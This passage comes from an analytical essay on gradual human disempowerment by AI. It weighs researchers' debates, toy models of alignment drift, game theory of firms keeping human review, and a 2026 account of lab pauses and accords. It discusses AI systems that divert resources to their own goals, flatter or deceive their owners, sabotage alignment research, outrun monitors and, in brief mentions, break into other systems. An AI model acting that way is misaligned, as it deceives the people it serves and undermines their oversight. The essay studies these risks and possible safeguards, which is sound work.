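- Its members wouldn't expect to die, so they would have little selfish reason to act. They would only be wasting a future that most of them had stopped caring about.
- Some would refuse to deal with people whom they considered wicked, even when a deal would benefit both sides, as in some long-running wars.
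- The AI systems couldn't vouch for one another.

The last of these is a serious problem for Kosoy's proposal. To confirm that another country's AI would keep a promise, one country's AI would have to inspect the other's training data and code. The other country would refuse, because the inspecting AI is also unverified and might pass on what it learns. Each AI needs the other to be inspected first. In the example with two rivals, neither can tell a sincere policy from a pretence, so cooperating may not be worthwhile even though both would like to.

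Davidson's story ends with AI systems that give their owners a little value and divert more than 99% of the resources to their own goals. This is hard to reconcile with the assumption that no AI seeks power, even if every system would stop when told to. The story fits that assumption better if the resources go into proxies instead, as when factories raise their output figures by making things nobody wants.

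He found the story coherent but unlikely. Cultures often change radically because older generations die, and he expects that in this future they mostly wouldn't. He also expects power to be more concentrated than in the story.

He then supposed that researchers *had* solved alignment. Companies might still not sell truthful AI, because truthful answers make the companies look bad and customers prefer flattery. Governments would want systems that justified their policies. Eventually the companies might deceive themselves, until even their staff had no truthful system to ask. The few remaining truth-seekers could copy winning strategies, but they might own less than 1% of the world's wealth and would lose any vote on what to do with the rest.

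Davidson found this more convincing than he had expected, but still doubted it. He reasoned that customers would insist on the truth wherever they could check, and that systems trained to be truthful there might be truthful elsewhere. Employees would also have strong reasons to want honest AI themselves. Sharma and colleagues (2026) found that users gave above-average approval to conversations that might disempower them, which supports the part of the story about customers. But the story also depends on a company denying honest AI to its own managers, and the finding isn't evidence that one would.

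### Whose adviser?

When Greenblatt wrote that "we" would ask AI systems for advice, Jan Kulveit asked who "we" would be. Organisations develop and deploy most AI, and he expects them to align it with themselves rather than with any individual person. He thinks organisations serve people much less well than they seem to. Even a prime minister or a chief executive partly serves the institution, which rewards its leader with money and status for keeping it strong. Kulveit doubted that anyone was seriously trying to align current AI with individual people.

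He imagined an official who asks an AI system about her situation. It politely agrees that she is being disempowered and says that only a massive reform of government would help. This answer is honest but useless to her, because government-aligned systems are watching the AI and it can't advise her on anything that might destabilise the government. It offers her some mental health tips instead.

Greenblatt conceded that people would be in trouble if they aligned every AI system with something like a charity's mission statement, but he thought powerful people were too savvy to do this with their own organisations. Some institutions might well deceive the public, but he didn't believe that very powerful people would let the organisations they run deceive them before they had asked anyone for advice. Kulveit's point seems strongest for ordinary officials and weakest for someone like a founder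 who controls most of her company's votes. If so, it again suggests a world in which a few people keep effective control and most lose it.

Even an adviser that works for one person may not help her much if she asks for the wrong things. Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, proposed a "Law of Conservation of Wisdom", which holds that if people lack wisdom, an AI system that tries to satisfy their preferences won't create it. Someone may want above all to avoid causing trouble, or to avoid questioning her religion or her politics. An AI system that respects these wishes is doing what she wants, even if she ends up miserable or dead as a result.

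Christiano and others often infer that an AI was misaligned when its owner ends up with an outcome she hates and the AI could have prevented it. Byrnes replied that people's preferences conflict, so no system can satisfy all of them. When a choice has a good consequence and a bad one, the AI can change what the person prefers by making either one more salient.

Byrnes also gave the optimistic side, without deciding which side he believed. Developers could build AI that gives more weight to a user's considered preferences than to her wish to avoid trouble. The wisdom would then come from the developers, who may not be wise either. Competition might also discourage them from selling such a system. And because a machine that steers people towards wisdom has some control over them, developers might have only one chance to get it right.

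Kulveit said he had had similar thoughts. He worries that a system that tries to work out where someone's conflicting values lead could end up almost anywhere, including somewhere terrible. But he added that existing AI systems already do a good deal of this, and that the results sometimes seem surprisingly sane.

Byrnes's law can't be quite right as a general rule, because advice often makes people wiser. A patient who wants to avoid bad news may still change her mind when a doctor tells her plainly what will happen. Much depends on whether the adviser brings up the danger without being asked. But if the law holds even roughly, having one person own everything wouldn't help, because an unwise world ruler with an obedient adviser would have the same problem.

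### The price of following advice

Duvenaud accepted that Greenblatt had found an objection the paper didn't directly address. If an AI system were really aligned with someone, it should find a way to help them escape a trap in which everyone competes and everyone loses. Duvenaud replied that the outcome depends on how much people must give up to coordinate. If they must give up little, we might be fine, but if they must give up a lot, we might "walk into a trap with eyes wide open". Even an adviser that describes the trap perfectly may be unable to reduce that sacrifice.

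He gave the example of a government that uses an AI system slightly smarter than any human. Some officials want it to care about world peace and others want it to put the country first, so they give it a muddled mix of instructions. The system never arranges cooperation with other countries, because factions inside the government keep competing to rewrite the instructions. Everyone outside the resulting power structure permanently loses influence.

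David Krueger, another co-author, argued that asking for advice is too slow. If AI can simulate a human meeting in seconds, he wrote, an organisation that takes hours or weeks to let people decide is committing suicide. Greenblatt answered that people should let AI make all the decisions if it is aligned with them. He only expected them to ask it at some point how to keep their own power, not to ask for advice instead of letting it run things.

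Krueger's better argument is that a well-informed person might knowingly accept the risk of a misaligned AI. An honest AI system might tell its owner that it can build a successor that will beat her rivals but has only a 90% chance of being aligned. Krueger thinks people would often say yes. If they did so for ten generations of AI, the chance that every one was aligned would be 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, even though nobody had deceived them. After 20 generations it would be about 12%. A single owner with no rivals could wait until each successor was 99% likely to be aligned, which would raise the ten-generation chance to about 90%. The gap between 35% and 90% is a coordination failure, and honest advisers alone wouldn't remove it.

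He also described two competing teams of people and AI systems, A and B. Team A tells its AI to become as powerful as possible by the end of the week. Team B does the same but requires that its people stay in charge. Only the more powerful team survives. Krueger predicted that this would be Team A, but that its people would no longer be in control.

Greenblatt asked why only one team could survive, and why B's AI should be weaker. If alignment is solved, B's system can seek power just as A's does and still let its people decide what to do with the results. He granted that B would be worse off if alignment was not yet solved. Suppose B's lead over A is equally likely to be anything from three months behind to three months ahead. B stops for a month to work on alignment, with a 1/2 chance of success, while A doesn't stop. B then has a 1/3 chance of still being ahead, so it wins and stays in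 control with probability 1/6, compared with 1/2 if alignment had already been solved.

Greenblatt thought the crux might be how often people would have to make the sacrifices that alignment requires. He expects them to do so roughly once, while he took Krueger to think they would have to keep doing so.

| Times that B stops for a month | Chance that B is still ahead | Chance that B is ahead and every attempt at alignment worked |
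|---|---|---|
| 0 (alignment already solved) | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 33% | 17% |
| 2 | 17% | 4% |
| 3 | 0% | 0% |

People who care about staying in control have a fair chance if there is a single payment, but none if there are three, unless A cares too and the teams agree to slow down together. Krueger also expects that checking whether a system is aligned will stay expensive even if aligning it becomes easy, so people who assume their system is fine will win. The example makes the race as harsh as possible, since the loser gets nothing. If both teams could survive, B would lose only some of its influence with each delay.

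### Can AI stay half-aligned?

Proxy drift without power-seeking requires AI systems to stay somewhere between very badly and very well aligned for decades. We would expect some very badly aligned systems to seek power, which the supposition excludes, and very well aligned systems would give their owners honest advice.

Davidson suspects it wouldn't last. During those decades, millions of AI researchers could be working on alignment, thinking more than 100 times as fast as people. If they were aligned enough to make real progress, they would produce better-aligned successors, which would make even faster progress. If they made little progress, they might be sabotaging the work, which is power-seeking. Or they might not want to help beyond getting a good score. In that case they wouldn't hide what they were doing, so Davidson thinks people would probably notice and try to fix them, though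 this might accidentally create AI that did seek power.

We can use a simple model to see why the middle might be unstable. Let the gap between what an AI system pursues and what people want be a number between 0 and 1. Each generation of AI is harder to align, so the gap doubles unless somebody reduces it. The current generation does the research to reduce it, and removes a share of the gap equal to 1 minus its own gap. With a gap of 0.4, it removes 60%, leaving 0.16, which doubles to 0.32 for the next generation.

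| | Start | After 1 generation | After 2 | After 3 | After 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starts fairly well aligned | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| Starts badly aligned | 0.60 | 0.72 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Starts fairly well aligned, but 0.10 of the gap never shows up in any test | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.26 | 0.19 | 0.13 |

The first two rows show Davidson's two outcomes. A gap of exactly 0.5 would stay there, but a gap slightly above or below would move away from it. The last row differs only in assuming that researchers can't remove a flaw that none of their tests detect. The gap then falls towards 0.10 and stays there, so AI can remain partly aligned indefinitely. The numbers are invented, and the undetected part of the gap might also grow as the systems took on more complicated work.

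Christiano's story would lead us to expect a hidden gap, since its figures still look excellent after things have gone wrong. Davidson himself saw ways partial alignment could persist. It might be very hard to say what a person would want on reflection in a complicated situation, and it might get harder as AI became smarter. If people also lost interest in the problem, they might assign a shrinking fraction of their AI researchers to it.

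Someone in the 2025 discussion, trying to explain Kulveit's view, gave another reason why the middle might last. AI may be superhuman at most work but still bad at understanding slow social change, because companies train it for what sells and there are few examples of such problems to train it on. Its misalignment might also show only over long periods. An honest adviser could then miss the danger and tell an owner it saw none. Another participant objected that gradual progress can still be very fast, so AI might need only months or years to become reliable over almost any length of time.

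Davidson inferred that work on gradual disempowerment can mostly wait, because a slow problem gives people time to understand it, and by then they would have powerful AI to help them. An AI takeover or a coup might leave no time to respond. The inference holds if AI advisers keep getting better at seeing the problem, but not if they learned what a good outcome looks like from the same metrics as everyone else.

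## When rivals manage to hold back together

In the 20-firm example, each firm decides only once whether to keep people reviewing its AI system, and they all drop review. Real firms decide again every month or quarter, and they can often see what their rivals did last time. A firm that would gain by dropping review now may keep it if it expects the others to respond later. Agreements sometimes last this way without a court or regulator to enforce them.

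### Catching a defector in time

Suppose the 20 firms agree to keep review, and each promises to drop it for good if it learns that another firm has done so. While they all keep the agreement, each gets 0 a round. A lone defector gets 4 a round until the others find out. After that, all 20 firms go without review, and each gets −15 a round.

Let δ be the weight that a firm puts on the next round compared with this one, a number between 0 and 1. If the others find out after k rounds, the defector's total payoff is

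[4(1 − δ^k) − 15δ^k] / (1 − δ).

A rival gains nothing by defecting if this is 0 or less, which is true when δ^k is at least 4/19. So δ must be at least about 0.21 if the others find out after one round, 0.86 if it takes them ten rounds, and 0.97 if it takes 50.

Ordinary impatience hardly threatens the agreement. A firm that values next year's profit at 90% of this year's would still comply even if its rivals needed almost 15 years to catch it cheating. But δ also depends on the chance that there will be a next round. A firm may think that somebody could soon win the race outright, after which nothing it did earlier will affect its payoff. For such a firm, the table shows how long rivals can take to detect cheating before the agreement breaks down, ignoring ordinary impatience.

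| Chance each month that the race ends | Longest delay in detection that the agreement can survive |
|---|---|
| 1% | About 13 years |
| 10% | 14 months |
| 30% | 4 months |
| 50% | 2 months |

An agreement between AI companies would therefore be hardest to keep when they believe the race is nearly over, even if they are wrong.

A defector may also gain a lead so large that retaliation no longer hurts it. It then gets 4 a round forever, and no value of δ is high enough to deter it. Even partial immunity raises the δ required. When detection takes ten rounds, δ would have to be about 0.98, rather than 0.86, if retaliation left the defector with −1 a round instead of −15.

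The other firms also have to carry out their threat, even though each loses only 1 a round from one defector and 15 from dropping review in response. If they can talk to one another, they will be tempted to forgive, and a defector who expects this won't be deterred. A shorter punishment is more credible, and for patient firms three rounds of retaliation are enough to outweigh ten rounds of cheating, since 3 × 15 is more than 10 × 4. A fine would be better because it costs the other firms nothing, but somebody must have the power to collect it.

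The number of firms matters less than we might expect. Suppose each unreviewed system causes total damage of 20, shared equally among all the firms. The threshold for δ^k is then about 0.06 with five firms, 0.21 with 20, and just under 0.25 with thousands. Having fewer firms helps mostly by reducing false accusations. If each firm has a 0.5% chance of being wrongly accused each month, an agreement among 20 firms has nearly a 10% chance of collapsing each month even if nobody cheats. With five firms, the chance is about 2.5%.

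### A handful of powers

Carl Shulman is optimistic about AI for a similar reason. In the discussion under Critch's post on the production web, he argued that a few governments could force a slowdown if the alternative would destroy them. They are few enough to bargain with one another, and rich enough to give up a lot for safety while staying ahead of everyone else. They already regulate companies and invade small countries for much less serious reasons than human extinction, and they have avoided destroying one another with nuclear weapons.

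Shulman put the economy of the United States, its NATO allies and Japan at over $40 trillion, China's at over $14 trillion and the world's at over $130 trillion. At market exchange rates, the world economy was about $85 trillion in 2020, so these powers' share was more than 60%. Shulman's figures imply only about 42% because his world total appears to be adjusted for the lower prices in poorer countries, while his other figures are not. He also said the AI and computing industries were even more concentrated.

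He also said his argument would be undermined if AI let tiny firms or countries match the superpowers, in AI or in weapons of mass destruction, before the superpowers could block them. There would then be many players, and some might have little to fear from retaliation.

Critch asked Shulman how confident he was that the American and Chinese cultures would not race to the bottom in giving up control of their technology. Critch estimated at least a 10% chance of a race that ends in human extinction. He said his estimate had fallen significantly over about three years because computer scientists had become more willing to discuss bad outcomes and governments were pressing to regulate the industry. Shulman didn't give a number, but he thought that reasonably good one-to-one alignment would remove most of the risk, and that the more important coordination problems come earlier, between the people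 developing AI.

Critch's scenario needs only two players, so a small number of powers doesn't rule it out. It also develops gradually, which weakens Shulman's argument considerably. He expected leaders to act because they would face their own imminent death, as in a nuclear war, and he contrasted this with the unselfish, long-term motives needed to limit climate change. Proxy drift without power-seeking AI looks more like climate change, because the harm is slow, the figures may look excellent, and some of the people who would have to act are doing well.

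Another participant in the discussion, who drew the same two comparisons, suggested that the many times nuclear war nearly broke out are evidence of a strong pressure away from the worst outcomes. This is some comfort, but we could only be discussing those occasions if none of them had ended in war.

### Ozone, missiles and carbon

Governments have tried to hold back together before, and their record roughly fits the conditions in the 20-firm example.

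| | Few players? | Quick detection? | Credible response? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone | A few chemical companies made most of the CFCs | Good overall, though one illegal source took years to find | Limits on trade with countries outside the agreement | Countries phased out about 99% of the chemicals |
| Nuclear arms | Two countries held most of the weapons | Good for missile launchers | Each side could match the other | From about 70,000 warheads to about 12,000 |
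| Climate | Four emitters produce about 60% of fossil carbon dioxide, but nearly 200 countries negotiate | Fairly good | Almost none | Fossil emissions are more than 60% higher than in 1990 |

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limited CFCs and other chemicals that damage the ozone layer. It restricted trade in them with countries that stayed out, and rich countries later paid for poorer ones to switch. The ozone layer over most of the world should return to its 1980 condition by about 2040. The agreement has also survived cheating. Emissions of CFC-11, a banned chemical, began to rise after 2012, and scientists reported the rise in 2018. They traced much of it to eastern China, the Chinese government cracked down, and emissions fell again. The delay of about six years in detecting the cheating did little lasting harm because the damage grew slowly and the cheats gained no lead that protected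 them from a crackdown.

An arms control limit can hold but fail to achieve its purpose. In 1972 the first SALT agreements froze the number of American and Soviet missile launchers, which satellites could count. The number of launchers became a proxy for the size of the two countries' strategic arsenals, which grew by thousands of warheads as they fitted more to each missile. That same year governments agreed to ban biological weapons but did not provide for inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly ran an enormous weapons programme for about two decades. Later treaties counted warheads and allowed inspectors in, and both arsenals shrank greatly, though the end of the Cold War must explain much of this. New START, the last treaty limiting the two largest arsenals, expired in February 2026.

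In climate policy, governments are much better at detecting excess emissions than at responding to them. They can estimate emissions quite well from records of fuel use. But Canada announced its withdrawal from the Kyoto Protocol in 2011 without penalty, and under the Paris Agreement each country sets its own target.

Restraint also costs more in some cases than in others. Chemical companies could develop substitutes for CFCs fairly cheaply, while replacing coal and oil was very expensive for a long time. In the 20-firm example, if dropping review saved 2 instead of 5, the threshold for δ^k would fall from 4/19 to 1/19, so an agreement would hold even if cheating took much longer to detect. Technical work that makes safe AI cheaper may therefore also make agreements about AI easier to keep, which is a reason not to treat alignment and coordination as alternatives.

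These cases suggest that two or three leading AI companies might be able to hold back if they could see what the others were doing. But the cases are weak evidence, because they differ in many other ways and we already knew how they turned out when we chose the conditions.

### What companies and governments did in 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, its self-imposed rules. It had previously promised to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that month that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This is roughly what we would expect from the 20-firm example, where a firm that can't rely on its rivals to stop would lose a lot by stopping alone and prevent little of the harm.

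In June, Anthropic asked developers to build a verifiable way to slow down or stop together if AI began improving itself faster than society could manage (The Next Web, *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI*). Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark described the alternative as powerful technology developed "at breakneck speed by a variety of actors" (To Vima). That same week, OpenAI argued that no single lab should decide the pace and that democratic governments must set the rules (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

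An open letter called *Pacing the Frontier* followed in July, the month when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. The letter wasn't binding, but in August OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks, as it described in *Path to Astra* (September 2026), and Anthropic paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. In September OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models, according to *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (News, 2026). Each company acted alone. OpenAI later complained that it had lost ground by pausing without knowing whether other labs were applying comparable standards.

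Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a way out of this in September. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gives three steps:

1. Each leading company lets independent evaluators work inside it with access like that of employees.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones, with attention to how anyone could verify it.

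Anthropic committed only to letting evaluators in, which would make it easier for others to see what it was doing. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) points out that Anthropic made no promise to slow down by itself. Amodei wanted the American government to exempt rival companies from antitrust law, the obstacle Critch had mentioned in 2021, so that they could discuss the pace of development. He also compared a "speed limit" on self-improving AI to the SALT treaties, and thought such a limit was at the edge of what was possible.

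Other AI leaders responded quickly. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, Sam Altman of OpenAI also agreed to let evaluators in. Elon Musk endorsed the call, but said that research itself was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also supported the proposal. The US and Chinese governments did not support it. Alberto quotes President Trump as saying that "whoever wins AI wins", and the Chinese newspaper *Global Times* as calling the proposal an attempt to curb China's AI development. His account is secondhand, but it fits what the two governments did next.

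On 29 September Trump and six technology companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that it covered internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. The accord is voluntary, and a company that ignores it faces no legal penalty.

The United States and China had also agreed a few days earlier to hold talks on AI and set up a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which match closely except that the White House says "super intelligence" where Beijing says "AI". The summit ended without a formal agreement on AI (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026, *Before the first AI crisis*). Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the talks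 would take place by November.

An incident channel doesn't impose any limits, but it could stop one government from mistaking a runaway system for an attack by the other. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, written just before Trump and Xi Jinping were due to meet again on 18 and 19 November, quotes an investor asking whether the text defines an "incident" and who would be on each end of the line. It also quotes Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, who thought an AI arms control treaty very unlikely for the foreseeable future.

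### Restraint by 30 November

Both companies published new proposals on 30 November. Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, until January, and would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress on safety. He said no incident had prompted the delay. The company would also wait 14 days before using a new advanced model to help build its successors. Business Standard's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving* reports that he recommended a wait of 60 to 90 days for the whole industry.

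METR's evaluators, whom Anthropic had let in since October, found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. If going without the newest model halved the company's speed, a 14-day wait would set it back about a week for each new model, and the longer wait would set it back four to six weeks. The actual delay would be smaller, since researchers could keep using the previous model. Even so, Anthropic chose the shorter wait for itself and the longer one for everyone together, as we would expect from a company in a prisoner's dilemma.

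Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, wants a law to require costly safety measures. His outline covers risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI self-improvement, and rules on the pace of development. He still calls a pause "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that some safety experts thought the proposal too weak, and that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders had a bill to ban superintelligent AI.

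In *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed shared limits on how far AI may surpass people. The industry could loosen these limits as safeguards improved. Companies would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before crossing each threshold. OpenAI had already asked for common measurements and incident reports in September, in *Building standards for the next phase of AI*. But InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) notes that OpenAI's November proposal leaves open how anyone would enforce the limits and what governments would do.

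| Step | Who took it | What it restrained |
|---|---|---|
| Training pauses, August and September | OpenAI and Anthropic, separately | Some training for a limited time |
| Embedded evaluators, from September | Anthropic, then OpenAI, each by its own promise | Secrecy about safety practices |
| White House accord, September | Six companies and the president | Nothing by law |
| US–China talks and incident channel, September | Two governments | Nothing directly |
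| Delayed training and 14-day wait, November | Anthropic alone | When it trains and uses new models |

None of these steps is legally enforceable. California's SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks, carries penalties but doesn't limit the pace of development. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi complains that Anthropic wrote one framework for that law while keeping its own policy alongside it. He also thinks the companies haven't given evaluators the full access they promised, because they have intellectual property to protect. This matters a lot if other companies' willingness to hold back depends on what the evaluators can see.

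The restraint was also limited in practice. *Страх от загуба на контрол* (2026), a Bulgarian news article, reports that both companies kept releasing frontier models through the autumn and said they meant to moderate the work rather than stop it. Anthropic released two in November, although Business Standard reports that it had also recently paused general releases. So 2026 is better evidence that AI companies will make small sacrifices for caution than that they will make large ones. The record is also very short, and in the 20-firm example an agreement can appear to hold until someone discovers the cheating.

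### Limits on pace and limits on drift

Most of these steps concern how fast companies build new AI. Several were prompted by incidents in which agents broke into other people's systems, the kind of behaviour that the assumption of no power-seeking AI excludes. Even if every lab trained its models six weeks later, there could still be police systems that minimise complaints and news systems that keep people contented.

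More time could help with drift, depending on how people use it. Amodei thought the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense because nobody could have said what to do with the extra time. He thinks this has changed because current models can teach researchers a lot about what goes wrong. That is plausible for failures that show up in a laboratory, but less clear for problems that appear only after a company or government has relied on a model for years.

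One part of OpenAI's proposal comes closer to addressing drift. The company warns that even a fully aligned system could escape human control if it became much more capable than people can understand. It therefore wants the first threshold to depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model, which it says becomes harder as models improve. Such a rule would apply even to systems that never resist human control.

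But a limit needs a measure, and OpenAI suggests using perplexity, which is based on how well a model predicts the next piece of text, together with other evaluations. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that the figures are hard to compare between labs and miss improvements that come from step-by-step reasoning. According to InfoCom, outsiders can't verify OpenAI's published figures. A company under a perplexity limit could keep improving its models in ways the measure misses, much as the superpowers added warheads without adding launchers.

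The 20 firms would have the same difficulty with their agreement on review. Each can check whether its rivals still employ reviewers and whether a reviewer approved each decision, but it can't easily check whether the reviewer understood the decision. Under competitive pressure, the firms may keep the part of review that others can see and neglect the rest. All 20 would then be keeping their promise, even though their reviewers were approving almost everything they were sent.

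Another commenter on Critch's post thought something better might be possible, which he called safety through constant vigilance. If AI systems honestly pursued a somewhat faulty measure, people could keep them in check by reducing competitive pressure and building strong institutions to monitor them. He saw Christiano's later catastrophe story as a possible counterexample, because people in that story try this approach and it works only for a while. It fails because their auditors can no longer tell real warnings from false ones, and a treaty that every country kept would not have given them better auditors.
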